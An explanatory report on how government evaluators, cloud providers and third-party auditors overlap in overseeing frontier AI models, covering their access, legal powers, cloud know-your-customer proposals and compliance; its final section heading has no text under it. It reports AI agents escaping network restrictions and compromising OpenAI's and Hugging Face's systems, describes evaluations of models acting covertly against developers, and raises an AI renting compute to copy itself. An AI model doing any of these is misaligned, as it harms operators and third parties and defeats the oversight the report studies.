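# Overlapping oversight of AI deployments by government evaluators, cloud providers and third-party auditors

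## Who checks an AI deployment, and where do their checks overlap?

AI oversight means checking AI systems, and the companies that build them, against rules for preventing harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer is the company that trains such a model and is responsible for its release. Developers still do much of the safety testing themselves. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports this of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Three kinds of outsiders now take some part as well.

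Government evaluators are public bodies that test models or inspect their developers. They include the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026), the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the European Union's AI Office. Cloud providers rent out the computing power developers use to train and run models, or sell access to models they host. Third-party auditors are organisations outside both the developer and government that test models or check a developer's safety claims. Those that mainly test models are usually called evaluators. Oversight overlaps when two or more inspectors examine the same system, firm or risk.

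### From training to sale

While a developer trains a frontier model on rented machines, its own safety staff can examine almost everything, including the training data, saved versions of the unfinished model (checkpoints) and records of what went wrong. The cloud provider can see much less, though it knows who is renting and how much computing they use. Outside auditors have rarely been involved this early, but that may change with embedded evaluators, auditors whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced the field's first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November by announcing agreements with four organisations. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI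 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

A model can cause harm before anyone can buy it, while the developer's engineers are testing it and using it for their own coding and research. Inspections that begin only at release come too late for such harm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of those of another AI company, Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps, and no customer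 was involved.

Government evaluators and most auditors work in the last weeks before release. CAISI, still under its old name, had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, some on models the public had never seen. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that private evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

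Then the model goes on sale, partly through the developer's own service and partly through a cloud platform, where a bank or a hospital rents it. The cloud provider now knows who the buyers are as well as who the developer is. CAISI's agreements allow it to keep testing after release. Auditors, however, mostly stop their checks once the model is released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that assessments were one-off and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. A hospital may therefore be using a version that nobody outside the developer has tested.

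| Inspector | Mandate | Source of authority | What it sees | When it looks | Whom it reports to | What it can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | Find and reduce risks in the company's own models | Company policy | Nearly everything, if management allows | Throughout | Management, sometimes a board committee | Fix the fault; delay or halt a release if management agrees |
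| Government evaluator | Assess risks to the public and national security | Voluntary agreement (CAISSI, UK AISI); statute (EU AI Office) | Models, often with safeguards removed; some documents | Mostly just before release, sometimes after | Government, with feedback to the developer | Warn; in the EU, also demand changes and seek fines |
| Cloud provider | Protect its service and enforce its terms of use | Contract with its customer | Customer identity, payments, computing use; more where it hosts the model | As long as the customer rents | Its own management | Suspend or end the service |
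| Third-party auditor | Test models or check the developer's claims | Contract with the developer | What the contract opens to it | For an agreed period | The developer, and the public through reports | Warn, publish, or walk away |

Outside the EU, only the developer and the cloud provider, of the four, can directly halt a deployment, and both earn money while the model runs. A cloud provider is what lawyers call a gatekeeper, a private firm that can block wrongdoing by withholding a service its customer needs, but it may rely heavily on that customer's revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The same company can also hold both roles. Google and Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI as developers, and both sell cloud computing.

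### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

Writers on AI use these three words loosely. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, use "audit" for all three activities. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for checks on the technology and "assurance" for the wider job, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage and colleagues make finer distinctions, which are more useful for comparing inspectors because each activity can go wrong in its own way.

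An evaluation measures or describes some property of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For instance, the nonprofit SecureBio spent four business days measuring the biology capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. The result describes the model under test conditions. It does not by itself establish whether anyone has broken a rule or how the model will behave elsewhere.

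In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. The evaluation nonprofit METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. An audit of a model can include an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the test and the audit as the formal process around it. An audit always needs a claim or a standard to check against, which an evaluation may not have.

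Monitoring means continuing to watch either a running system for signs of trouble or a company for changes that would make an old audit conclusion false. In the OpenAI incident, for example, engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but nobody connected it with anything else, and they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

### Four ways for checks to overlap

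The simplest overlap is the same check done twice. A developer measures how well its model can break into computer systems, and CAISI measures it again. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI evaluates models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. The White House completed a voluntary framework for such hacking tests in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Repeating a test guards against carelessness and, if the second tester has no stake in the release, against a flattering result, but it does little about a flaw in the method itself. Government evaluators from nine countries and the EU now belong to one international network, which completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International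 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods make results comparable, but they also raise the chance of common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several checks fail together. The value of a repeated check depends heavily on that chance.

Inspectors can instead run different checks on the same risk, since a model that could fool one check might not fool the others. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators all examine the risk that a model might act against its developer's intentions. Apollo Research will assess whether models could do so covertly and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training.

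Some checks happen in sequence, at successive stages. Brundage and colleagues give the example of milk, which farmers and cooperatives test raw, the processing plant tests again on arrival, and government regulators sample at random along the supply chain. For AI, the sequence is the developer's tests, then CAISSI's, then whatever the cloud provider requires of a buyer. A later inspector can catch what an earlier one missed, but may also assume that the earlier one did the job. An important difference is that the processing plant can refuse milk, while CAISSI has no comparable power to refuse a model.

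In nested oversight, one inspector checks the work of another. Transluce's assignment is partly of this kind, because it examines OpenAI's own testing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a fuller example from finance. US law created it in 2002 to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes in other industries. They found that in nuclear power cybersecurity, public bodies both judge the evidence and audit the auditors, while plant operators' own staff help collect the evidence. However, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, warned in its work on AI accountability that strict credential requirements could shrink the already small supply of auditors.

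### What a developer can comply with

"Compliance" has at least three meanings here, because three kinds of rule are in play.

Courts can enforce both general business law and statutes written for AI. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and take away profits from the practices he calls risky. Both of his claims rest on general law. Among the statutes written for AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the EU's code of practice partly covers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

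A voluntary pledge is enforced only through reputation, at least at first. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone further and promised embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi judges that the November agreements plausibly satisfy the White House document but fall short of Altman's promise.

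The remaining kind is the developer's own published safety policy, often called a frontier safety framework, in which the company writes the rules it then has to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of these documents and gave seven of them 0% for the involvement of internal audit. It found that only two companies, G42 and Anthropic, had firmly committed to third-party compliance reviews. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a company claims only that it "thought about safety", an auditor can confirm the claim and the public still learns almost nothing, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well.

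These categories overlap. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta's complaint calls OpenAI's own safety promises deceptive. That would make a voluntary statement part of a case under binding law. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

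Whether the checker is a government evaluator, a cloud provider or a third-party auditor, a developer can respond by changing its conduct or only its paperwork. Paper compliance means meeting a rule's documentation requirements without the conduct the rule is meant to secure. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a company that records a genuine internal objection only after making the decision, when the objection can no longer affect it. They suggest that a better measure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. By that measure, some outside checking has already had an effect, since Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release and developers then addressed them. However, the developers chose to make those changes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do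 without other tools to back them (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### Two rival expectations

More inspectors should catch more violations, since each brings its own expertise and access. A developer that expects several inspections also has more reason to fix problems beforehand. Brundage and colleagues also consider it safer to spread oversight among institutions with different incentives and ways of failing, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one institution's blind spots or the politicians it answers to.

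More inspectors may instead leave no one answerable. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the tendency of each party to do less because others share the duty. A government evaluator may trust the auditor to have read the internal records, while the auditor assumes the government has tested for weapons risks and the cloud provider assumes both have done their work. Rosenbacke and colleagues blame the structure more than any lack of diligence, because different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and nothing connects them.

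The two expectations could both be right. Adding an inspector could make it more likely that someone notices a fault but less likely that anyone acts on it. Determining which effect is larger would require knowing how much each inspector finds that the others miss, and whether inspectors put in less effort, or developers fix fewer problems, when more inspectors are added.

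## What can government evaluators examine, require and stop?

CAISSI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office all examine frontier models, but only the AI Office can legally make a developer cooperate. The other two depend on consent, which a developer can narrow or withdraw. In September 2026 UK AISI no longer had access to new American models, although British law had not changed.

| Body | Access | Legal force | Budget | Publication | Sanction |
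|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Voluntary agreements | $10 million a year | Stopped releasing its safety reports by August 2026 | None of its own |
| UK AISI | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Voluntary agreements | Roughly $80 million a year | Research and some test results | None |
| EU AI Office | Documents, models and, if necessary, source code | Binding EU law | Part of the European Commission's budget | Limited by a duty to protect trade secrets | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of a model |

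The British figure is an estimate based on ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

### CAISSI's voluntary agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

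CAISI has fairly deep technical access. It can test in classified facilities and bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. However, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. In the longer version of the story carried by the Mexican outlet N+, he said a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

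CAISI has much weaker legal powers. A company can leave its agreement at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, and CAISI cannot subpoena documents or delay a release. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability could lawfully skip the test and release the model anyway. Developers stay partly to protect their reputations and partly because leaving might provoke Congress to legislate. The administration's dislike of regulation weakens the second reason.

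The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. The Next Web attributes this to his connection with Anthropic, which the administration was then fighting. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The size of the centre's staff is unclear. The Next Web reports fewer than 200 people, but $10 million would come to only about $50,000 for each of 200 people, before any spending on computing. Either the real number is much lower or the centre has other funding.

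By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. CAISSI may not have broken any promise, since the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the halt leaves auditors and cloud providers with very little published material if they want to build on CAISSI's work or check it.

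### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for examining the models that score highest.

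The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable.

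The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which could come before the public release that news reports often cite. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if the review is too short, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or major developers decline to take part.

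The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or models that act against their developers' intentions. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISSI itself. The US government therefore has two overlapping routes for testing the same models, and outsiders can't tell how the agencies divide the work.

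The public can't tell what government evaluators can examine, require or stop, because the White House's evaluation framework is secret. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House was reported to have no plans to publish it and to intend to show it only to selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Axios. Developers of open-source models largely got no preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. That could matter commercially, since a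 company that knows the rules can plan its releases around them.

Classification explains some of this secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the benchmark for deciding which models are covered is classified. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to it and attackers could learn from it. The case for keeping the framework's procedures secret is weaker, and an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish unclassified material.

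The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The full text apparently was still not public by early December.

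The results are also hard to see because neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman chose to mention it. He called the process "productive", but that doesn't reveal what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

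The NSA helps set the standard for a covered model, and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside party able to catch the agency's errors. It proposes nested oversight, in which government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluation standards while federal agencies kept the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities. But they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

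### Guidance for agents that break the rules

The June order mainly addressed what people could do with a capable model. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for a different danger, AI agents that take actions nobody asked for and undermine the limits their operators set. ExecutiveGov, which covers the federal government, reports that the practices apply to incidents during training and evaluation, the stages at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. CAISSI developed the practices with the NSA and CISA, drawing on established guidance for responding to cyberattacks.

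The voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under them, a developer should watch for unexpected activity, shut down the behaviour, confirm that it has contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), that Trump's AI task force had said on 9 October that developers "must" report security incidents. If that refers to the same guidance, "must" is too strong, because a company that kept an incident quiet would be ignoring advice, although it might still break some other law.

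### How Washington can stop a model anyway

Other parts of the US government have powers over AI companies that CAISI lacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which may be the same episode. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to offer its Mythos model to more customers. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

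The government could also use export controls to restrict a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the June order rules out requiring a license to release a model but leaves export controls unchanged, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. Developers may therefore have a reason to avoid the voluntary process, because asking the NSA whether a model is covered could help the government justify restricting its sale abroad.

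The United States can sometimes stop a deployment, but through bodies other than its main evaluator. These bodies can intervene without a failed test or a broken safety rule. The Pentagon, for example, acted over a developer's refusal to permit certain military and surveillance uses. Developers could conclude that to avoid trouble they should stay on good terms with the administration, rather than comply with safety rules.

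### UK AISI can test but not compel

The British government set up its institute in 2023, and Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Companies give the institute access only voluntarily, so it cannot order them to hand over a model or documents, make repairs or delay a launch.

The institute has influence because it is useful to developers. A developer may want a capable outside team to find a weakness before criminals do, and developers have fixed problems that the institute reported. The institute has much less influence when its interests and the developer's differ, as when a repair would delay a valuable product or another government asks the developer to keep the institute out.

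### The EU AI Office can demand answers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act against them, using powers that increase in severity.

Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, or to appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a software interface or to the source code. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks on a European scale. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring such a request, refusing access or giving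 misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

These powers would answer several complaints about the American arrangement. A developer cannot withdraw to avoid difficult questions, and the office can examine internal documents as well as the model's behaviour. But a developer doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale before an investigation has properly begun. The Act also applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so a company may be able to avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. In spring 2026, before the enforcement powers began, the EU was still pressing for access to Anthropic's original Mythos model to strengthen European cyber defences.

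No fine, compulsory evaluation or market restriction under these powers appears to be on the public record so far, though four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" with a developer before a formal demand, and if the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. A company might therefore change its conduct after private discussions without any visible penalty, and the public record doesn't show whether any company has.

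### Who gets to test first?

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official said the government made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and because the developers were American companies. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

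Anthropic had already held back Claude Mythos 5.1. Its announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Then on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to the institute. Anthropic would not comment to Politico, and OpenAI would not comment to Bloomberg, so it isn't clear how much the companies were obeying the White House and how much they were making their own choice.

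The American security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and it could leak from any extra organisation given access. These risks are a reason for any tester to handle the model carefully, but they don't explain why an allied government's specialist institute should have to wait, particularly if it might spot something the Americans had missed.

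The request worked, to the extent it did, because the UK had no legal claim on the models. The US government did not need to negotiate with the UK or issue an order. It could ask two companies that had far more to lose by annoying it than by disappointing the UK government. The two governments' tests were less independent than they looked because both depended on the same developers, and one of the governments could put pressure on those developers. This was a common-cause failure of access, which better testing methods at UK AISI would not have prevented.

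American and British evaluators can test a model one after the other without losing anything if they have enough time, but they often don't. Private evaluators may get less than two weeks before a release, and if American officials used the whole period, the British team might not receive the model until the public did. The British tests could still find faults, but the developer would have to fix a product already in use.

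On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters relayed the story but received no immediate response from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the original request. The reported reversal only permits early access, so developers can still refuse, and the White House can repeat its request. The Telegraph's report does not establish that UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

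The EU is less exposed to this kind of request, because a developer selling a model in Europe couldn't defy the AI Office just because the White House wanted it to. The White House could still cause the same loss of access by persuading the developer not to sell the model there.

### Should testing move closer to the White House?

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. By then Trump had created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according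 to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Supporters of a closer relationship expect it to give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI could use both, and OpenAI, which it tests, has urged policymakers to fund it better. CAISSI can find a danger but cannot act on it, whereas the White House directs agencies that can. Closer ties might get a warning to someone with authority before a release date. The White House can also bring the companies together. On 3 December its task force met the six signatories of the voluntary White House accord and agreed target dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

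Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. The administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and a report that delayed a leading model would conflict with that goal. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Associated Press contrasts the government's approach to AI with car safety, where government researchers crash-test vehicles, publish the data and set national standards.

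The Office of the National Cyber Director shows the danger of concentrating decisions in one office. It asked developers to keep models from British testers, and it sent the letter refusing to release key documents about the American tests. Each decision may have had a defensible reason, but the same office limited both a second opinion on the models and public scrutiny of the American tests.

The timing complicates the critics' case, because the White House removed Burns in April and CAISSI's public reports had stopped by August, both before the Associated Press described the new reporting arrangement. Formal independence within the Commerce Department hadn't prevented either, so reversing the new arrangement would achieve little by itself. Regular publication would probably do more, because Congress, foreign evaluators and auditors could then see when a finding had changed or disappeared.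 The case for moving closer is weaker because the promised benefits hadn't arrived by November, when CAISSI still had $10 million a year and no permanent director.

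## What can cloud providers see and enforce?

CAISI can examine a model closely but can't stop its release, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a developer's access to its computers but usually can't tell whether the developer has followed a safety rule. What the provider can see depends on whether it is renting out machines or running a finished model for customers, and the largest providers do both.

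### Renting machines to a developer

When a developer runs its own software on thousands of rented AI chips, the cloud provider keeps payment and usage records and collects data on hardware performance, which it needs for billing and repairs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these ordinary records are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to estimate how much computation the job has used.

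A provider can estimate a job's total operations by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, the top speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the job achieved. For example, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 10^24 operations in 30 days at 40% of top speed. The provider may have to guess the fraction, but even if the guess is wrong by half, the estimate would be close enough to distinguish a frontier training run from a university experiment.

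Providers can learn very little about safety from these records. Heim and colleagues found that a provider can't currently verify what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular evaluation, without looking directly at the customer's code and data. A provider could therefore host a training run without knowing whether anyone had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

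Contracts and encryption keep most of that material from the provider, and customers would be reluctant to rent from a company that read their code. The EU's data protection law covers information about individuals and puts fewer limits on information about companies, so a record of which company rented how many chips raises few privacy problems. Training data is more sensitive because it can contain personal information.

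Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove that it had run a required test, for example, without handing over the model. The hardware hides a customer's code and data even from the owner of the data centre, but it can also produce evidence of what ran. Heim and colleagues say this use needs more research. Without such evidence, the technology would only reduce what the cloud provider knows.

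### Hosting a finished model

When a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, or an OpenAI model through Microsoft, its prompts and the model's answers pass through software run by the cloud company. The cloud company could technically inspect them, but how far it does so depends mainly on its own terms of service.

In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service described automated screening for abuse. Microsoft employees could read flagged prompts and answers, which the company kept for up to 30 days, but approved customers could opt out of that storage and human review. Amazon said that abuse detection in its Bedrock service was fully automated and that nobody read prompts or answers. Google's Vertex AI also used automated screening, and Google could keep suspicious prompts for its staff to examine. All three companies reserved the right to suspend a customer. They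 revise these terms fairly often, so the rules for a customer depend on which version applies.

The developer learned much less than the cloud provider. Microsoft said that OpenAI could not see Azure customers' prompts, and Amazon said that it did not pass prompts or answers to the companies whose models it hosted. These limits are reasonable, since a hospital may choose a cloud platform precisely to keep patients' details from an AI company. But they also keep evidence of misuse from the people who know the model best. Someone whom Anthropic had banned from its own service might try again through a cloud platform, and neither company would necessarily connect the two accounts. Google's Gemini models are an exception because Google is both the developer and the cloud provider.

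### The know-your-customer proposal

A know-your-customer check requires a business to establish who a customer is and what they will use the service for. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed borrowing this requirement from banking. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

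The proposed scheme has four parts. The government would set a computing threshold, measured in total operations, high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and would revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would check the identity of customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would build a team to run the scheme, and the United States would persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes.

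Egan and Heim prefer controlling rented computing to controlling chip sales because a provider can end a rental at any time, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip. They oppose a complete ban on Chinese customers because they think it would make American companies lose business and push China to develop its own supply. They also raise the possibility that an AI system might try to rent computers to copy itself. Checking that every large customer is a real legal entity could stop that, unless the system used a real company as a front.

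### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues then extended the idea from identifying customers to helping enforce AI regulation. They proposed four functions and judged how feasible each was with 2024 technology.

| Function | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic attackers if customers do their part; inadequate against well-resourced experts |
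| Record keeper | Record who uses how much computing | High; providers already keep much of this |
| Verifier | Check identity, type of job and amount of computing | Likely for large jobs; not for code, data or safety tests |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end a customer's access | High for a whole account; not yet possible for a particular model |

A cloud provider can close an account or turn off a job that it considers suspicious, but it can't reliably find every job running one dangerous model without looking inside the customer's work. Closing the whole account could cut off safe models that hospitals and other businesses depend on.

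Verification could be more useful if the provider checked a document instead of the model. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. A similar rule could require a certificate from an evaluator before deployment. The evaluator would make the technical judgement, and the provider could stop any model that lacked a certificate. However, the provider would miss any fault that the evaluator missed, because it would rely entirely on the certificate.

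Critics can object that the scheme invites surveillance. Heim and colleagues answer that it would apply to a small number of companies running jobs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that providers could keep detailed records to themselves unless an investigation required them. That answer is fairly convincing for rented machines, but it would be much less so if governments extended the scheme to hosted models, where the records could include what millions of people typed.

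Evasion is a harder problem. A developer could divide a training run among several providers, each of which would see a job below the threshold. It could disguise the type of job, claim to be training several small models or move to a country with weaker rules. Common reporting standards would make it easier to add up the computing power a developer uses across providers, but competing providers would then have to share information about their customers. Egan and Heim wanted the government to explain how providers could do so without breaking competition law.

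Some developers own their data centres, so they have no outside cloud provider to check them. Egan and Heim left this case open for further research. Heim and colleagues argued that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. They are probably right that the same reporting duties should apply, but a company that reports on itself doesn't provide an independent check. A government evaluator or auditor would have to examine these developers' computing records directly.

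### The 2024 rule that stalled

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed requiring American cloud providers to run "customer identification programs". Providers would have had to identify the real owners behind accounts, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), and to report foreign customers' training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. They would also have collected foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, according to Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024). Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have needed equivalent programs.

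The proposal had a large gap from an AI safety perspective because it did not require providers to verify most American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the requirement to domestic customers working at the frontier, because an American developer could also train a dangerous model.

BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked part of its legal basis, the 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025, and it apparently hasn't done so since. The other part, a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity from Trump's first term, remained in force. BIS has instead attached customer checks to its controls on chips. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made screening of remote users a condition of licensing some chip sales to China.

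### The November 2026 rule on remote access

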